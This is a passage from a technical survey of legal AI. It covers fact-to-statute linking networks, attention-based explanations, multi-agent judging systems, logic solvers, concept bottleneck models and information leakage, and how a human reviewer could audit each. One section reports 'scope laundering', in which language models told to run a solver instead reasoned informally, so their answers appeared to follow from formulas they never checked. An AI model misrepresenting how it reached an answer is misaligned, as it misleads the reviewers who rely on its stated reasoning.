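A separate random forest classifier, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labels each clause of an article as a premise or a conclusion. The network multiplies each of the article's vectors by its weight, attaches the label, and passes the result through another layer, keeping the highest number at each position. It repeats this at every level, joins the results, and converts them into a probability. The system records a link if the probability is above 0.6.

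Each decision to match a fact to an article presents an auditor with a smaller version of the whole-case problem. The model takes in two texts and outputs one label, and the only trace of its reason is a set of attention weights, which have the same weaknesses here as in any other network. But the reviewer has much less text to check, just one sentence and one article, and a lawyer can judge whether they match without knowing how a convolutional network works.

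### Accuracy on links and on whole cases

Ge and colleagues trained the network on 80% of the cases for each crime, used 10% to adjust it and tested it on the remaining 10%, only about 60 cases per crime. They then trained a version of the same network that read all the facts of a case as one text of up to 200 words and predicted the articles for the whole case. To compare the two versions fairly, they also scored the fine-grained network's results by case.

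| What the score covers | Crime | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single links | Traffic | 0.905 | 0.913 | 0.909 |
| Single links | Injury | 0.940 | 0.907 | 0.923 |
| Articles per case, network trained on links | Traffic | 0.970 | 0.960 | 0.963 |
| Articles per case, network trained on links | Injury | 0.944 | 0.900 | 0.910 |
| Articles per case, whole-case version | Traffic | 0.826 | 0.930 | 0.861 |
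| Articles per case, whole-case version | Injury | 0.799 | 0.889 | 0.809 |

The best existing text-matching model tested had an F1 of 0.878 for traffic cases and 0.902 for injury cases when matching single facts to articles. The premise and conclusion labels account for about one point of the new network's lead.

Even with an F1 above 0.9, the network makes errors that a reviewer would need to find. The average traffic fact matches 3.26 articles, so a case with six facts has about 20 correct links. At these error rates, the network would miss about two of them and add about two wrong ones. Training on more negative pairs raised precision and lowered recall, so the researchers could adjust the balance between wrong and missing links. A system meant for human review should probably aim for higher recall, since a missing link is harder to notice than a wrong one.

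Training on links raised case-level F1 by about ten points for both crimes, almost entirely through higher precision. The whole-case version found almost as many of the right articles but added many more wrong ones.

A list of articles can also be correct when some of the links behind it are wrong. If an article belongs to three facts and the network finds only one of those links, the article still appears on the list. But a single false link can add an article that doesn't belong. The case-level score of 0.963 is therefore not evidence that 96% of the table behind the list is correct.

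### Why the comparison favours links

The network trained on links had far more training data than the whole-case version. The annotators' table contains 385,826 answers, but only about 51,000 (589 × 56 + 600 × 30) remain when it is reduced to one list per case. The experiment therefore measures the combined value of extra annotation and of matching facts one at a time. A court deciding how to spend an annotation budget would want to know what happens if the lawyers spend the same month labelling many more cases with plain lists.

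*Automatic Charge Identification from Facts* (Paul, Goyal and Ghosh, 2020) comes close to that comparison. The researchers trained ten models to choose among 20 charges, first using 4,268 Indian Supreme Court cases labelled only as wholes, then using just 120 of those cases, in which legal experts had also marked the charges that each sentence indicates. All ten models had a higher macro-averaged F1 on the test cases after training on the 120. The researchers' own model rose from 0.443 to 0.566, and one built on the language model BERT rose from 0.267 to 0.515.

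This suggests that sentence labels are much more useful for training than case labels, but the two training sets also differed in how the facts were extracted. The experts extracted them by hand for the 120 cases, as they did for the 70 test cases, while a program with an F1 of 0.84 extracted them for the 4,268 cases. Some of the gain may therefore come from cleaner text. Training on the same 120 cases without the sentence labels would have separated the two effects, but the paper doesn't report doing this.

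The whole-case version was also at a disadvantage because of its longer input. The program keeps only the first 200 words, enough for nine or ten facts of average length. Most cases in the corpus probably fit, but Ge and colleagues designed their network for pairs of short texts and simply gave it a longer one. A classifier built for long cases, such as the paragraph-based model that Chalkidis and colleagues published the same year, would have been a stronger baseline. Ge and colleagues also cite earlier whole-case systems with an F1 of about 0.81 for comparison, and acknowledge that training on one crime at a time makes their task easier.

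Because the corpus covers only one crime, some articles apply to almost every traffic case, and the whole-case classifier sees almost no examples where they don't apply. The network trained on links sees many negative examples, since most sentences in a traffic case are irrelevant to any given article. This is an advantage of links, but it would be smaller in a corpus with many crimes, where burglary cases, for example, would provide the whole-case classifier with examples where the traffic articles don't apply.

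Training on one crime at a time also makes single sentences easier to interpret. "He then drove home" describes flight if it follows a collision and is irrelevant otherwise. The network processes one fact at a time, so its input doesn't include the collision, but in a corpus of traffic accidents, a collision can be assumed. This may partly explain why one network trained on both crimes did worse than two separate ones. Paul and colleagues likewise warn that a charge attached to a single sentence is only a rough estimate, because lawyers identify a charge from all the facts together.

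A matching network should in principle cope with new law, because it takes the article's text as input instead of learning a fixed label for each article. *Zero-shot Transfer of Article-aware Legal Outcome Classification* (2023) tested this on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Its model takes the facts of a whole case and the text of one article, and predicts whether the applicant alleged a violation of that article or, in a second task, whether the Court found one. Adding the article's text raised macro-averaged F1 on the second task from 61.2 to 67.1 (out of 100) without any fact-level labels, so part of the benefit of matching doesn't depend on linking individual facts to articles.

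However, the model did poorly on articles that were absent from its training data. For alleged violations, macro-averaged F1 was 73.5 on the five articles it had trained on and 7.3 on five others. The researchers then trained the model on the text of the new articles as well, paired with cases but without the answers. The best result was 13.9, or 22.5 when they swapped the two groups of articles. That experiment used whole cases, and matching single facts might transfer better. But these results, together with the drop that Ge and colleagues saw when they mixed two crimes, suggest that a court would need new annotation for each area of law, and again after a major reform.

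### From links to a prison term

Ge and colleagues also tested whether links help predict the sentence. They divided outcomes into five classes: exemption from punishment, short-term detention, and prison terms of up to one year, one to three years, and at least three years.

The predictor turns each fact *i* into a vector *f*ᵢ and each article *j* into a vector *a*ⱼ. Let *y*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the table links them and 0 if it doesn't. For each fact, the program adds up the vectors of the linked articles and feeds the sum, along with the fact's own vector, into a small network *G*:

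*g*ᵢ = *G*(*f*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ₁*a*₁ + … + *y*ᵢₖ*a*ₖ)

It then adds up the results for all the facts, *g*₁ + … + *g*ₜ, and predicts one of the five classes. The whole-case version receives the same facts and articles without the links between them. It combines all the facts into one vector and all the articles into another, and compares the two once.

Links between facts and articles raised macro-averaged F1 by up to 12.7%. Both the annotators' links and the matching network's links helped.

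The predicted sentence doesn't depend on the links alone, because each fact's own vector *f*ᵢ also goes directly into *G*. If a reviewer deleted every link in the table, the article part of the input would be zero, but the program would still predict a sentence from the facts. This predictor is therefore not a bottleneck model, in which the final decision can use only the recorded intermediate results. A wrong sentence could come from a wrong link or from something in the wording of the facts that the table doesn't record.

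It helps to give the predictor the facts as well as the links, because an article usually sets a range of punishments, and where a case falls in that range depends on details that a link doesn't record. For example, a broken finger and a broken spine may fall under the same article on injury, and a predictor given only the links would have to treat them alike.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the links themselves. The version with links processes the facts one by one, while the version without links merges them first, and separate processing might help even if the links were wrong. Retraining the predictor on randomly shuffled links would test this, but the researchers didn't try it. They describe one hit-and-run case in which the version with links predicted the right sentence and the other didn't.

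The study also did not test the claim that links make the results easy to verify. None of its experiments gave lawyers outputs containing errors and measured how many they found or how long it took. The fifteen annotators created the links but never audited the system.

### What later datasets and models found

Much of the field still predicts labels for whole cases. For instance, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal Judgment Prediction based on Knowledge-enhanced Multi-Task and Multi-Label Text Classification*, use the correspondence between articles and charges to predict both, but don't link either to single facts.

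*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), the closest successor to the Chinese corpus, presents 1,623 Indian Supreme Court cases in which legal experts marked 7,450 passages and linked each to one of seven sections of the Indian Penal Code, including those on murder, rape, cheating and rioting. Its cases are more varied than those in the Chinese corpus, which covers two crimes, but it includes far fewer provisions. The researchers stopped at seven sections because annotation, at 94 rupees per case, used up their budget. They also excluded cases in which a court had dropped the section in question, so a model trained on the dataset sees few charges that looked plausible but failed.

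Adhikary and colleagues fine-tuned whole-case classifiers on the section numbers, and separately prompted four language models to name the sections and explain each one. They didn't repeat the earlier experiment, because they trained no model to produce the links. The best classifier had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.75 for GPT-4, the best language model with explanations. This doesn't overturn the Chinese result, since the classifier had over a thousand training cases and GPT-4 had only a prompt with examples. The language models also date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones might close the gap. Asking for explanations seems to have helped slightly. F1 rose for three of the four models and fell for one, compared with prompts that contained examples but asked only for section numbers.

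The explanations matched the experts' passages poorly on ROUGE-L, which measures how much of one text's word sequence recurs in another, from 0 to 1. Passages marked by two human experts in the same case scored an average of 0.79 against each other, while GPT-4's explanations scored 0.31 against the passages the experts agreed on. Paraphrasing lowers this score even when an explanation is right, so the researchers also asked legal experts to rate how well each explanation supported the predicted section. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 out of 4.

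Some of the published ratings are hard to understand, though. In one case, the explanation for Section 201, which punishes people who make evidence of a crime disappear, is that the claimants wanted 12% additional compensation under a different statute. That explanation has the top rating of 4. In another case, the explanation for Section 506, criminal intimidation, is that the appellant took out a revolver and threatened to kill the complainant unless he withdrew his complaint, but it has a rating of 2. Examples like these make the average of 3.91 weak evidence that the links were sound.

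In one case from the study, about a disturbance at a hospital, GPT-4 correctly predicted the section on rioting but linked it to a passage about a scuffle, which isn't enough to establish that offence. The experts had marked the passage in which the appellant led a group that assaulted and threatened hospital staff. A score based only on section numbers counts GPT-4's answer as correct, but a lawyer who saw the passage could tell that the reasoning was wrong.

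Other projects have recorded part of the link between a fact and a statute. For *JUREX-4E* (2025), legal experts spent seven months writing out the elements of crimes under Chinese law, drawing on statutes, interpretations, guiding cases and scholarship, but they didn't connect the elements to the facts of cases. Annotators for *Making Judicial Reasoning Visible* (2025) read 488 paragraphs of criminal judgments and found 145 that apply a legal element to established facts. A classifier trained on these labels can find such paragraphs, but the labels don't identify the fact or the element. *An LLM-based Chain-of-Response Counter-Scam System* (2026) includes data that map descriptions of crimes to 160 provisions and, as a separate task, to 129 elements. The elements are more specific than the provisions, but each label still applies to the whole description.

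More recent systems tend to link facts to articles by prompting a language model instead of training on annotated pairs. *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration between Supervised Classification Model* (2025) breaks articles into elements and has a language model compare them with the facts. *LegalGraphRAG* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a component that checks the facts against a list of conditions for each candidate article. Prompting avoids the work of annotation, but it also means there are no gold labels for the links. The main results of *LegalGraphRAG* measure whether the predicted charge is right, so the accuracy of the individual checks is unknown.

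The best recent evidence on accuracy comes from *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested a system that assigns a separate language-model agent to each element of an offence. Each agent gathers the evidence for its element, and a final agent decides the case. The open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B named the exact charge in 47.7% of 128 criminal cases on its own and in 78.9% inside this system. The share fell to 71.1% when the researchers removed only the structure that organises the elements. An older method with one agent per element reached 73.4% with the same model.

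Those gains are large, but GPT-5.6 scored 89.1% with no such structure, so a stronger model can make up for its absence. But Claude Sonnet 5 still improved, from 78.1% alone to 93.8% inside the system. With only 128 cases, each percentage has a margin of error of several points, and the system includes other aids, such as a library of lessons from earlier cases. Tu and colleagues score the charge and the sentence, not the finding on each element, so this study also can't show how often a correct charge rested on a wrong link.

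*LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 3,414 legal questions, mostly from Chinese sources, and scores 27 classes of error, including matching facts to the wrong elements. A language model reads each agent's full working and marks the errors, using checklists that legal experts have verified. Across 18 agents, between 89% and 99% of attempts contained at least one error of any class, and some correct answers rested on wrong reasons. The rates would be lower on ordinary questions, because the researchers kept a multiple-choice or other closed question only if six models had all failed it four times in a row.

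## Other ways of recording a link, and whether the decision passes through it

Ge and colleagues' matching network records each link as yes or no. Other systems record a weight on a sentence, a written explanation or a logical condition. A reviewer can read all of these as links, but only some of them determine the outcome.

### Attention guided by the text of the statute

Pawar and colleagues built a classifier that compares every sentence of a case with the text of every candidate section. A language model called Sentence-BERT turns each sentence and each section into a vector of 768 numbers. For section *i*, learned matrices shorten the section's vector to a query *q*ᵢ and the vector of sentence *j* to a key *k*ᵢⱼ, each with 100 numbers. The better the two match, the more attention the sentence gets:

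*a*ᵢⱼ = *k*ᵢⱼ · *q*ᵢ / √100

As in the network of Ge and colleagues, exponentials turn these scores into weights that add up to 1, here across all the sentences of the case. The classifier multiplies each sentence's vector by its weight, adds up the results, and uses the sum to decide whether the section applies. It does this three times per section with different matrices, and the explanation is the sentence with the highest weight each time, so the reviewer gets one to three sentences for every predicted section. For Section 380 (theft in a dwelling or a place used to store property), for example, the model picked out a sentence in which the complainant finds a storage room open and machinery missing.

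The decision also uses sentences that the explanation leaves out, so the explanation only resembles a fact-level link. If a case has three sentences with match scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The explanation shows only the first sentence, although the other two have a third of the weight.

On the European human-rights cases, the design performed about as well as a hierarchical LegalBERT, with a micro-averaged F1 of 0.774 compared with 0.804 and a macro-averaged F1 of 0.763 compared with 0.747. It doesn't depend heavily on the wording of the law. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the statute vectors with random ones, macro-averaged F1 fell only from 0.763 to 0.692 on the human-rights cases and from 0.355 to 0.322 on the Indian ones. The model can evidently learn from past cases which sentences tend to accompany a section, so a high weight on a sentence doesn't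 show that it satisfies the section's conditions.

Researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) found that the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different weights could produce equivalent predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They found that the alternative weights did poorly on their diagnostic test, and argued that attention can be *an* explanation without being the only possible one. Attention weights may therefore be enough to show a reviewer where to start reading, but they don't rule out other causes of a prediction.

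Pawar and colleagues tested their explanations more directly. They used yes-or-no versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, checking whether the prediction itself changed.

| Test | Indian cases | Human-rights cases |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction disappears without the cited sentences | 43.0% of 59,087 | 12.2% of 1,657 |
| Prediction survives on the cited sentences alone | 70.9% | 90.2% |

In the human-rights cases, seven out of eight predictions stayed the same after the program deleted every sentence offered as the reason. Pawar and colleagues suggest that this is because long cases repeat themselves. That is plausible, since a beating may appear in the applicant's account, a medical report and a prosecutor's decision. If so, the deleted sentences would be an incomplete explanation of the prediction, but not a false one. However, a model that predicts a common article from almost any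 sentence would produce the same pattern. Deleting and keeping randomly chosen sentences would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### Links that language models write in prose

Pawar and colleagues also gave two language models, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o mini, a case summary and the text of one section, and asked whether the section applied and why. At least two of the paper's co-authors rated each sampled explanation from 0 (unacceptable) to 2 (satisfactory and specific). The average ratings ranged from 1.71 to 1.95.

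One of the explanations rated 0 concerned Section 34, which makes people who act with a common intention liable for each other's acts. The model correctly predicted the section, but its explanation listed four of the victim's relatives as the attackers. A reviewer who knew the case file would catch this immediately.

Pawar and colleagues had suggested that a nonsensical explanation would alert users to a wrong prediction. The high average ratings are not evidence for this, because the raters saw only explanations of correct predictions.

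The order in which a model writes also matters, because language models generate text from left to right and an answer can't depend on an explanation that comes after it. Under the simpler of their two prompts, the model answers first and then explains. Under the other, it lists what the case and the section have in common before answering. This raised Mistral's macro-averaged F1 from 0.195 to 0.237 on the Indian cases and from 0.543 to 0.619 on the human-rights cases, but made almost no difference to GPT-4o mini. A list written before the answer can influence it, but the model may still give an answer that doesn't follow from the list.

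More elaborate systems divide the work among several models. Liao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *VERDICT*, imitate a panel of Chinese judges with five language-model agents:

1. The court clerk reads the case and lists the important facts, such as intent, acts, consequences and severity. Its instructions forbid it to name articles or charges.
2. The judicial assistant searches a library of statutes for articles that resemble these facts and selects about five.
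3. The case-handling judge, a small model fine-tuned on legal cases, drafts an opinion that names one article and briefly matches the facts to its elements.
4. The supervisor checks the draft against the articles, similar past cases and "micro-directives", which are short rules that the system derives from cases it decided correctly. It passes the draft or rejects it with suggestions, for up to three rounds.
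5. The presiding judge reads the results and decides the article, the charge and the sentence.

In one example, a man named Zhang was drinking at a public barbecue stall when a stranger looked at him. Zhang beat the stranger with a beer bottle, causing a minor injury. The drafting agent chose Article 234, intentional injury. The supervisor rejected the draft because the attack took place in public and Zhang was venting his anger, and a micro-directive places such cases under Article 293, picking quarrels and provoking trouble. The final verdict correctly used Article 293. A reviewer can read the draft, the objection and the revision, and a criminal lawyer could dispute the objection.

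The system chose the right article in 90.6% of 8,199 cases decided after January 1, 2025. The language model DeepSeek-V3 reached 83.0% on its own with the same statute library, and the best competing system reached 86.5%. On the older CAIL2018 collection, the system scored 85.4% and the best competitor 84.0%. The system was much less accurate on prison terms, at 45.7% on the new cases and 39.8% on the old ones.

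Liao and colleagues tested the system with parts removed. On the new cases, article accuracy fell to 88.5% without the micro-directives, to 86.6% without any memory of earlier cases, and to 87.3% without the multi-agent workflow. None of these versions removes only the supervisor's check, so its contribution is unknown. The paper also doesn't report how often the supervisor rejected correct drafts.

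The written record doesn't determine the outcome either. In the paper's equations, the drafting agent works from the clerk's list of facts, but the prompt in the appendix also gives it the full case. The supervisor and the presiding judge receive the full case too. If the clerk omits or misstates a fact, the later agents can correct the mistake without the correction appearing in the list. They can also rely on something that isn't in the list. A draft that the supervisor has rejected can still reach the presiding judge, because the system moves on after the third round. The drafting agent's output format also puts the article number before the explanation, as in the simpler prompt above.

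### Conditions that a solver checks

A third approach translates the facts and the law into logical formulas and leaves the conclusion to a solver, a program that determines whether a set of formulas can all be true at once. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) gives a template for criminal articles. One formula states the conditions of the article as a whole, such as an actor, a regulated act and a protected result. Another states the conditions of a clause within it, and together they imply a range of punishment:

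article conditions ∧ clause conditions ⇒ penalty range

In the example, the clause for ordinary circumstances gives a penalty of 0 to 36 (presumably months), and the clause for serious circumstances gives one above 36 and up to 120. A language model may propose facts and matching provisions, but the solver has to validate the clause and the range.

The solver applies the formulas exactly, even to wrong inputs. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a drug case that is converted into a short record listing the drug as MDMA and the net weight as 6.0 grams. A Chinese judicial interpretation defines more than 20 but less than 100 grams of such drugs as a relatively large quantity. If the model that extracts the facts misplaced the decimal point and recorded 60 grams, the solver would put the case in that category, but the reviewer could check that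 single number against the case file.

The minute-book case shows what logic adds to a yes or a no. As a formula, Section 467 requires a document *d* to be both forged and of a special type:

Applies467(*d*) ⇔ Forged(*d*) ∧ Special(*d*)

If the record contains this rule and the fact Forged(minute book), the solver can't determine whether Section 467 applies, because nothing in the record establishes whether the minute book is a special document. Somebody has to add that it isn't one before the solver can rule out Section 467. The record then contains the reason, which was missing from the plain table of links.

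Lawyers constantly make such assumptions without writing them down. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much depends on them. The researchers took pairs of contract clauses and statements from a collection built on 607 confidentiality agreements. The task is to decide whether the clause supports the statement (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). They relabelled the pairs by strict logic. A clause *P* entails a statement *H* only if *P* and not-*H* can't both be true, and contradicts it only if *P* and *H* can't both be true.

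Under these rules, 71 pairs moved from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral, while only 20 changed in other ways. One clause, for example, allows a recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer would probably infer that the recipient may not use it for purposes outside the agreement, but strictly, that follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure. The two annotators agreed on only 81% of the labels, even with written guidelines.

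Wang and colleagues then compared several ways of using five language models. The table shows accuracy when the model answered directly, when it translated the text into logic and worked out the answer itself, and when the solver Z3 worked out the answer from the same translation. Always answering "neutral" would score 48%.

| Model | Direct answer | Model reasons over the logic | Solver runs on the logic |
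|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.1% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

The solver was less accurate than the model's own reasoning in every row. The errors come from the translations, since the solver only derives what follows from them. Some translations omitted an assumption, so the solver answered "neutral" where the annotators saw entailment. Others invented an assumption. For example, one model was given a clause about returning materials on request and produced formulas about permissions and about obligations that survive the contract, neither of which is in the clause. After three repair attempts, 23.6% of DeepSeek's translations and 28.7% of Llama's were still invalid programs, but none of Claude's were.

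The middle column has a different problem, which is that the models' answers did not come from the solver. Wang and colleagues instructed the models to run it, but the models only reasoned informally. The share of cases in which a model reported entailment or contradiction but the real solver returned "neutral" ranged from 15.3% (GPT-OSS) to 52.5% (Qwen). Wang and colleagues call this scope laundering. Qwen's figure falls to 28.6% when invalid translations are excluded. A reviewer who saw the formulas next to such an answer would naturally assume that the answer followed from them.

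A court therefore has to choose between Claude's informal answers, which were right more often, and the solver's answers, which were the only ones that followed from the record. An auditor can find a missing assumption in a solver's input and add it, but correcting the formulas beside an informal answer may not change the answer.

Stronger models may reduce the problem of translation. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law And Order*, had language models turn American tax forms and their instructions into programs, and tested the programs on returns that accountants had prepared. GPT-6's programs got 95% of the returns entirely right at the first attempt and 100% after automatic repair. GPT-5.5's programs, at a medium setting, got 17.5% right at the first attempt. Without a program, GPT-6 got 38% right, or 66% with web search.

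However, tax forms are much easier to translate than most law. The people who wrote the instructions have already done most of the interpretation and specified which numbers to add, subtract or compare. No such instructions exist for "dishonestly" or "relatively minor circumstances". Han and colleagues also point out that a program can run without errors and still encode a different rule from the one in the legal text, and that agreement on a finite set of returns doesn't prove agreement on all of them.

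A solver can also check the explanation for a decision without helping to make the decision. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses one to test explanations of benefits decisions against the statute. A failed test discredits the explanation, but the decision may still be correct.

### When the outcome has to pass through the links

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the standard formulation of a bottleneck model. One function, *g*, maps an input *x* to a list of concepts that people understand. Another, *f*, maps the concepts to the prediction:

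prediction = *f*(*g*(*x*))

In their main example, the model grades arthritis from knee X-rays. *g* estimates ten clinical features, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and *f* estimates the severity from those ten values alone. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change that value, and *f* recalculates the severity.

Koh and colleagues contrast this with two designs that look similar. A multi-task model predicts the concepts and the severity separately from the same image, so editing a concept has no effect on the predicted severity. A model with a side channel predicts the severity from both the concepts and the image. Editing a concept can change the predicted severity, but the image still influences it without passing through the concepts.

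Legal AI systems fall into the same categories. A classifier that comes with a table of links but never uses it is a multi-task model. VERDICT has a side channel because its later agents read the whole case. The sentence predictor of Ge and colleagues also has one, but a fixed rule produces their list of articles directly from the table of links, so the list does pass through a bottleneck. A solver works the same way if the system accepts its answer. *A Survey on Legal Judgment Prediction* (2022) describes another system, which answers a series of questions about a case and then predicts the judgment from the answers.

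Forcing a decision through a bottleneck can make it less accurate. The X-ray models were no less accurate than a standard network, with an average error of 0.418 grades against 0.441. But on a task with 200 species of birds, a model that had to work from 112 features such as wing colour got 24.0% wrong when its two parts were trained separately, against 17.5% for a standard network. Training the two parts together reduced the error to 19.9%, but it weakens the bottleneck because, as Koh and colleagues note, the model can then adjust its version of the features to suit the final task.

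### What a score can carry that a yes cannot

*g* usually outputs a score for each concept, such as 0.93, which contains more information than a yes or no. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates this with images of handwritten digits. The model had to tell odd digits from even ones using only two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The data contained no fours or fives, so the true value of both concepts was always no. A predictor that used the true values could only guess and would be right half the time, but the predictor that used the scores was right 69% of the time.

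The scores helped because they reflect how closely each image resembles a four or a five. Odd and even digits differ on average in this resemblance, and the second part of the model learned to use the difference, even though the first part had been trained without information about the final task.

In another test, the right answer depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck model had concepts for only two. A network given the true values of those two reached an AUC of 0.875 (the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one). The bottleneck model, with its two parts trained together, reached 0.999 because its scores for the two concepts also carried information about the third fact.

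Researchers call this information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information about the outcome *y* that the scores *ĉ* add to the plain yes-or-no values *c*:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* measures uncertainty in bits. Suppose a system records a link to an article on injury whenever the score is above 0.6, and passes the score itself to a program that predicts a long or a short sentence. Half of the linked cases end in a long sentence, so knowing only that the link exists leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Half of the linked cases have a score above 0.9, and 80% of these end in a long sentence, compared with 20% of the others. Knowing the score reduces the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, so the leakage is 0.28 bits.

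The difference in scores might come from the severity of the injuries, which would be legitimate, or from the writing style of one police station, where the prosecutors happen to ask for longer sentences. The reviewer sees the same "yes" in both groups and could confirm that every link is correct even if the defendants' sentences depended partly on who typed the report. Printing the scores wouldn't solve this, because a lawyer can judge whether a fact falls under an article but not whether the score should be 0.93 or 0.71.

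Passing on only the yes or no removes the extra information in the scores, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even yes-or-no answers to a modest number of meaningless, random concepts can reveal a surprising amount about the input. A legal table with thousands of cells could carry a lot of information this way. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reports that yes-or-no bottlenecks tend to be less accurate, and that designers have compensated with side channels, which let extra information through again.

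Leakage also requires a second stage that has been trained to use it. If a fixed rule computes the list of provisions from the links, only the links in Section 467's column determine whether that section appears, so stray patterns in other cells have no effect. This is a good reason to compute the list with a rule or a solver and to keep trained predictors for questions where the law leaves discretion, such as the length of a sentence within the range the law allows.

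Even with a bottleneck, a link might not be based on the fact it names. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found that the concepts in such models didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input image. The network of Ge and colleagues is partly protected from this problem because it reads one fact and one article at a time, so it can't base a link on a different sentence. A language model that reads the whole case before writing down its links could base a link on any part of the case.

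### The case for letting extra information through

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, because lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete and a model restricted to an incomplete list will be inaccurate. On the bird task with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds correctly. Adding 500 unlabelled channels raised this to 73.3%.

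Extra channels can make a model ignore corrections to its concepts, because it no longer needs the concepts to make its predictions. Espinosa Zarlenga's solution is to set all the concepts to their true values during training and penalise the model for any remaining mistakes. The model then learns to take the labelled information from the concepts and only the rest from the extra channels. With this training, corrections improved the predictions again. For each species, the model also shared on average 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted inputs with the strict model, close to the 4.5 shared by two strict models trained from different starting points.

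This is a good answer to the objection that leaky models can't be corrected, at least for birds. It is less useful to a court that wants to know why a particular decision was wrong. If the reviewer checks all 22 concepts and finds them correct, the error may be in the 500 channels that nobody can read. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model with an incomplete list of concepts can't fully explain its predictions either. The reply sets aside the worry that extra channels may carry spurious correlations, on the grounds that this is a general problem of neural networks. That worry is central for a defendant, because the channels could carry ethnicity or the name of a police station.

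The argument applies to some legal questions better than others. A strict bottleneck would be too crude for sentencing, where a broken finger and a broken spine may have the same link. It is better suited to deciding whether a provision applies, because the provision lists the conditions. If a model needs information beyond those conditions to predict that Section 467 applies, either the record omits part of the law or the model is using something the law doesn't allow.

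| Kind of link | What the system records | Must the outcome use it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no for one fact and one provision | A table of facts and provisions | Yes for a list read off the table by a fixed rule; no for a predictor that also reads the facts | The reason for each link stays hidden |
| Attention weight | The sentences with the most weight for each provision | No, the other sentences also count | The prediction often survives without the cited sentences |
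| Written explanation | Facts, articles and reasons in prose | No, if the deciding model also reads the case | A convincing text may have had no effect on the answer |
| Formal condition | Facts and rules as logical formulas | Yes, if the system accepts the solver's answer | The translation can omit or invent assumptions |
| Link score passed to a trained predictor | A number between 0 and 1 for each link | Yes, if there is no side channel | The number can carry information that the link doesn't name |

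## Tracing a wrong outcome to its source

A reviewer who knows an outcome is wrong still has to find the step that went wrong. Ge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hit-and-run case from their Chinese corpus. A taxi driver collided with an unlicensed motorcyclist riding on the left side of the road. The driver called the police, drove away, and removed his damaged mirror further down the road. The motorcyclist died in hospital.

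The annotators linked the case's six facts to eight of the 56 candidate articles. The corpus uses its own article numbers (its Article 1 is Article 133 of the Criminal Law).

| Fact | Linked articles |
|---|---|
| a. The taxi hits the motorcyclist, who has no licence and an unregistered motorcycle | 1, 2, 3, 15, 20, 41 |
| b. The driver calls the police, then leaves the scene | 1, 3, 17 |
| c. The motorcyclist dies in hospital | 2 |
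| d. A forensic report describes the victim | 2 |
| e. The driver fled without helping the victim and bears the main responsibility | 1, 3, 4, 17 |
| f. The victim bears secondary responsibility | 4, 20, 41 |

The whole-case version of the network listed Articles 1, 2, 3, 4, 13, 15 and 20. It wrongly included Article 13 and left out Articles 17 and 41. Article 17 defines flight from the scene of an accident. The prison-term predictor without links between facts and statutes gave one to three years, while the one with links correctly gave at least three years.

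Ge and colleagues credit the links between Article 17 and the two facts about flight, *b* and *e*. The whole-case system missed Article 17 and predicted too short a sentence, but separate models produced the list of articles and the sentence. The researchers ran the sentence predictor both on predicted articles and on the annotators' articles, which include Article 17, and they don't specify which run produced this example. The missing article may have caused the short sentence, or difficulty with long texts may have caused both errors.

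### How many pairs a reviewer has to read

A reviewer checking the whole-case list may have to compare each of its seven articles with each of the six facts, or 42 pairs. The annotators' table has only 18 links to read.

These counts make the saving look larger than it is, because a reviewer can stop at the first fact that supports an article. Going through the facts in order takes one comparison each for Articles 1, 2, 3, 15 and 20, and five for Article 4. Article 13 takes all six because no fact supports it, which brings the total to 16. With the table, a reviewer who only wants to confirm the list can check one link for each of its eight articles.

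The links help most when the decision applies the wrong article. If the table falsely linked a fact to Article 13, the reviewer would read and reject that one pair instead of reading six. In a case with 57 facts, the reviewer would read one pair instead of 57.

Links save much less work when the reviewer is looking for something missing. The full table pairs six facts with 56 articles, and 318 of its 336 pairs are blank. A reviewer checking only whether a whole article is missing has to compare 48 unlisted articles with the six facts, or 288 pairs. With the whole-case list, the reviewer has to compare 49 unlisted articles, or 294 pairs.

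The number of pairs is a crude measure of the reviewer's effort, since a traffic lawyer could dismiss most of the 56 articles at a glance. A system could also show the reviewer the blanks with the highest probabilities first. But a whole-case classifier also computes a probability for every article, so it could produce a similar shortlist.

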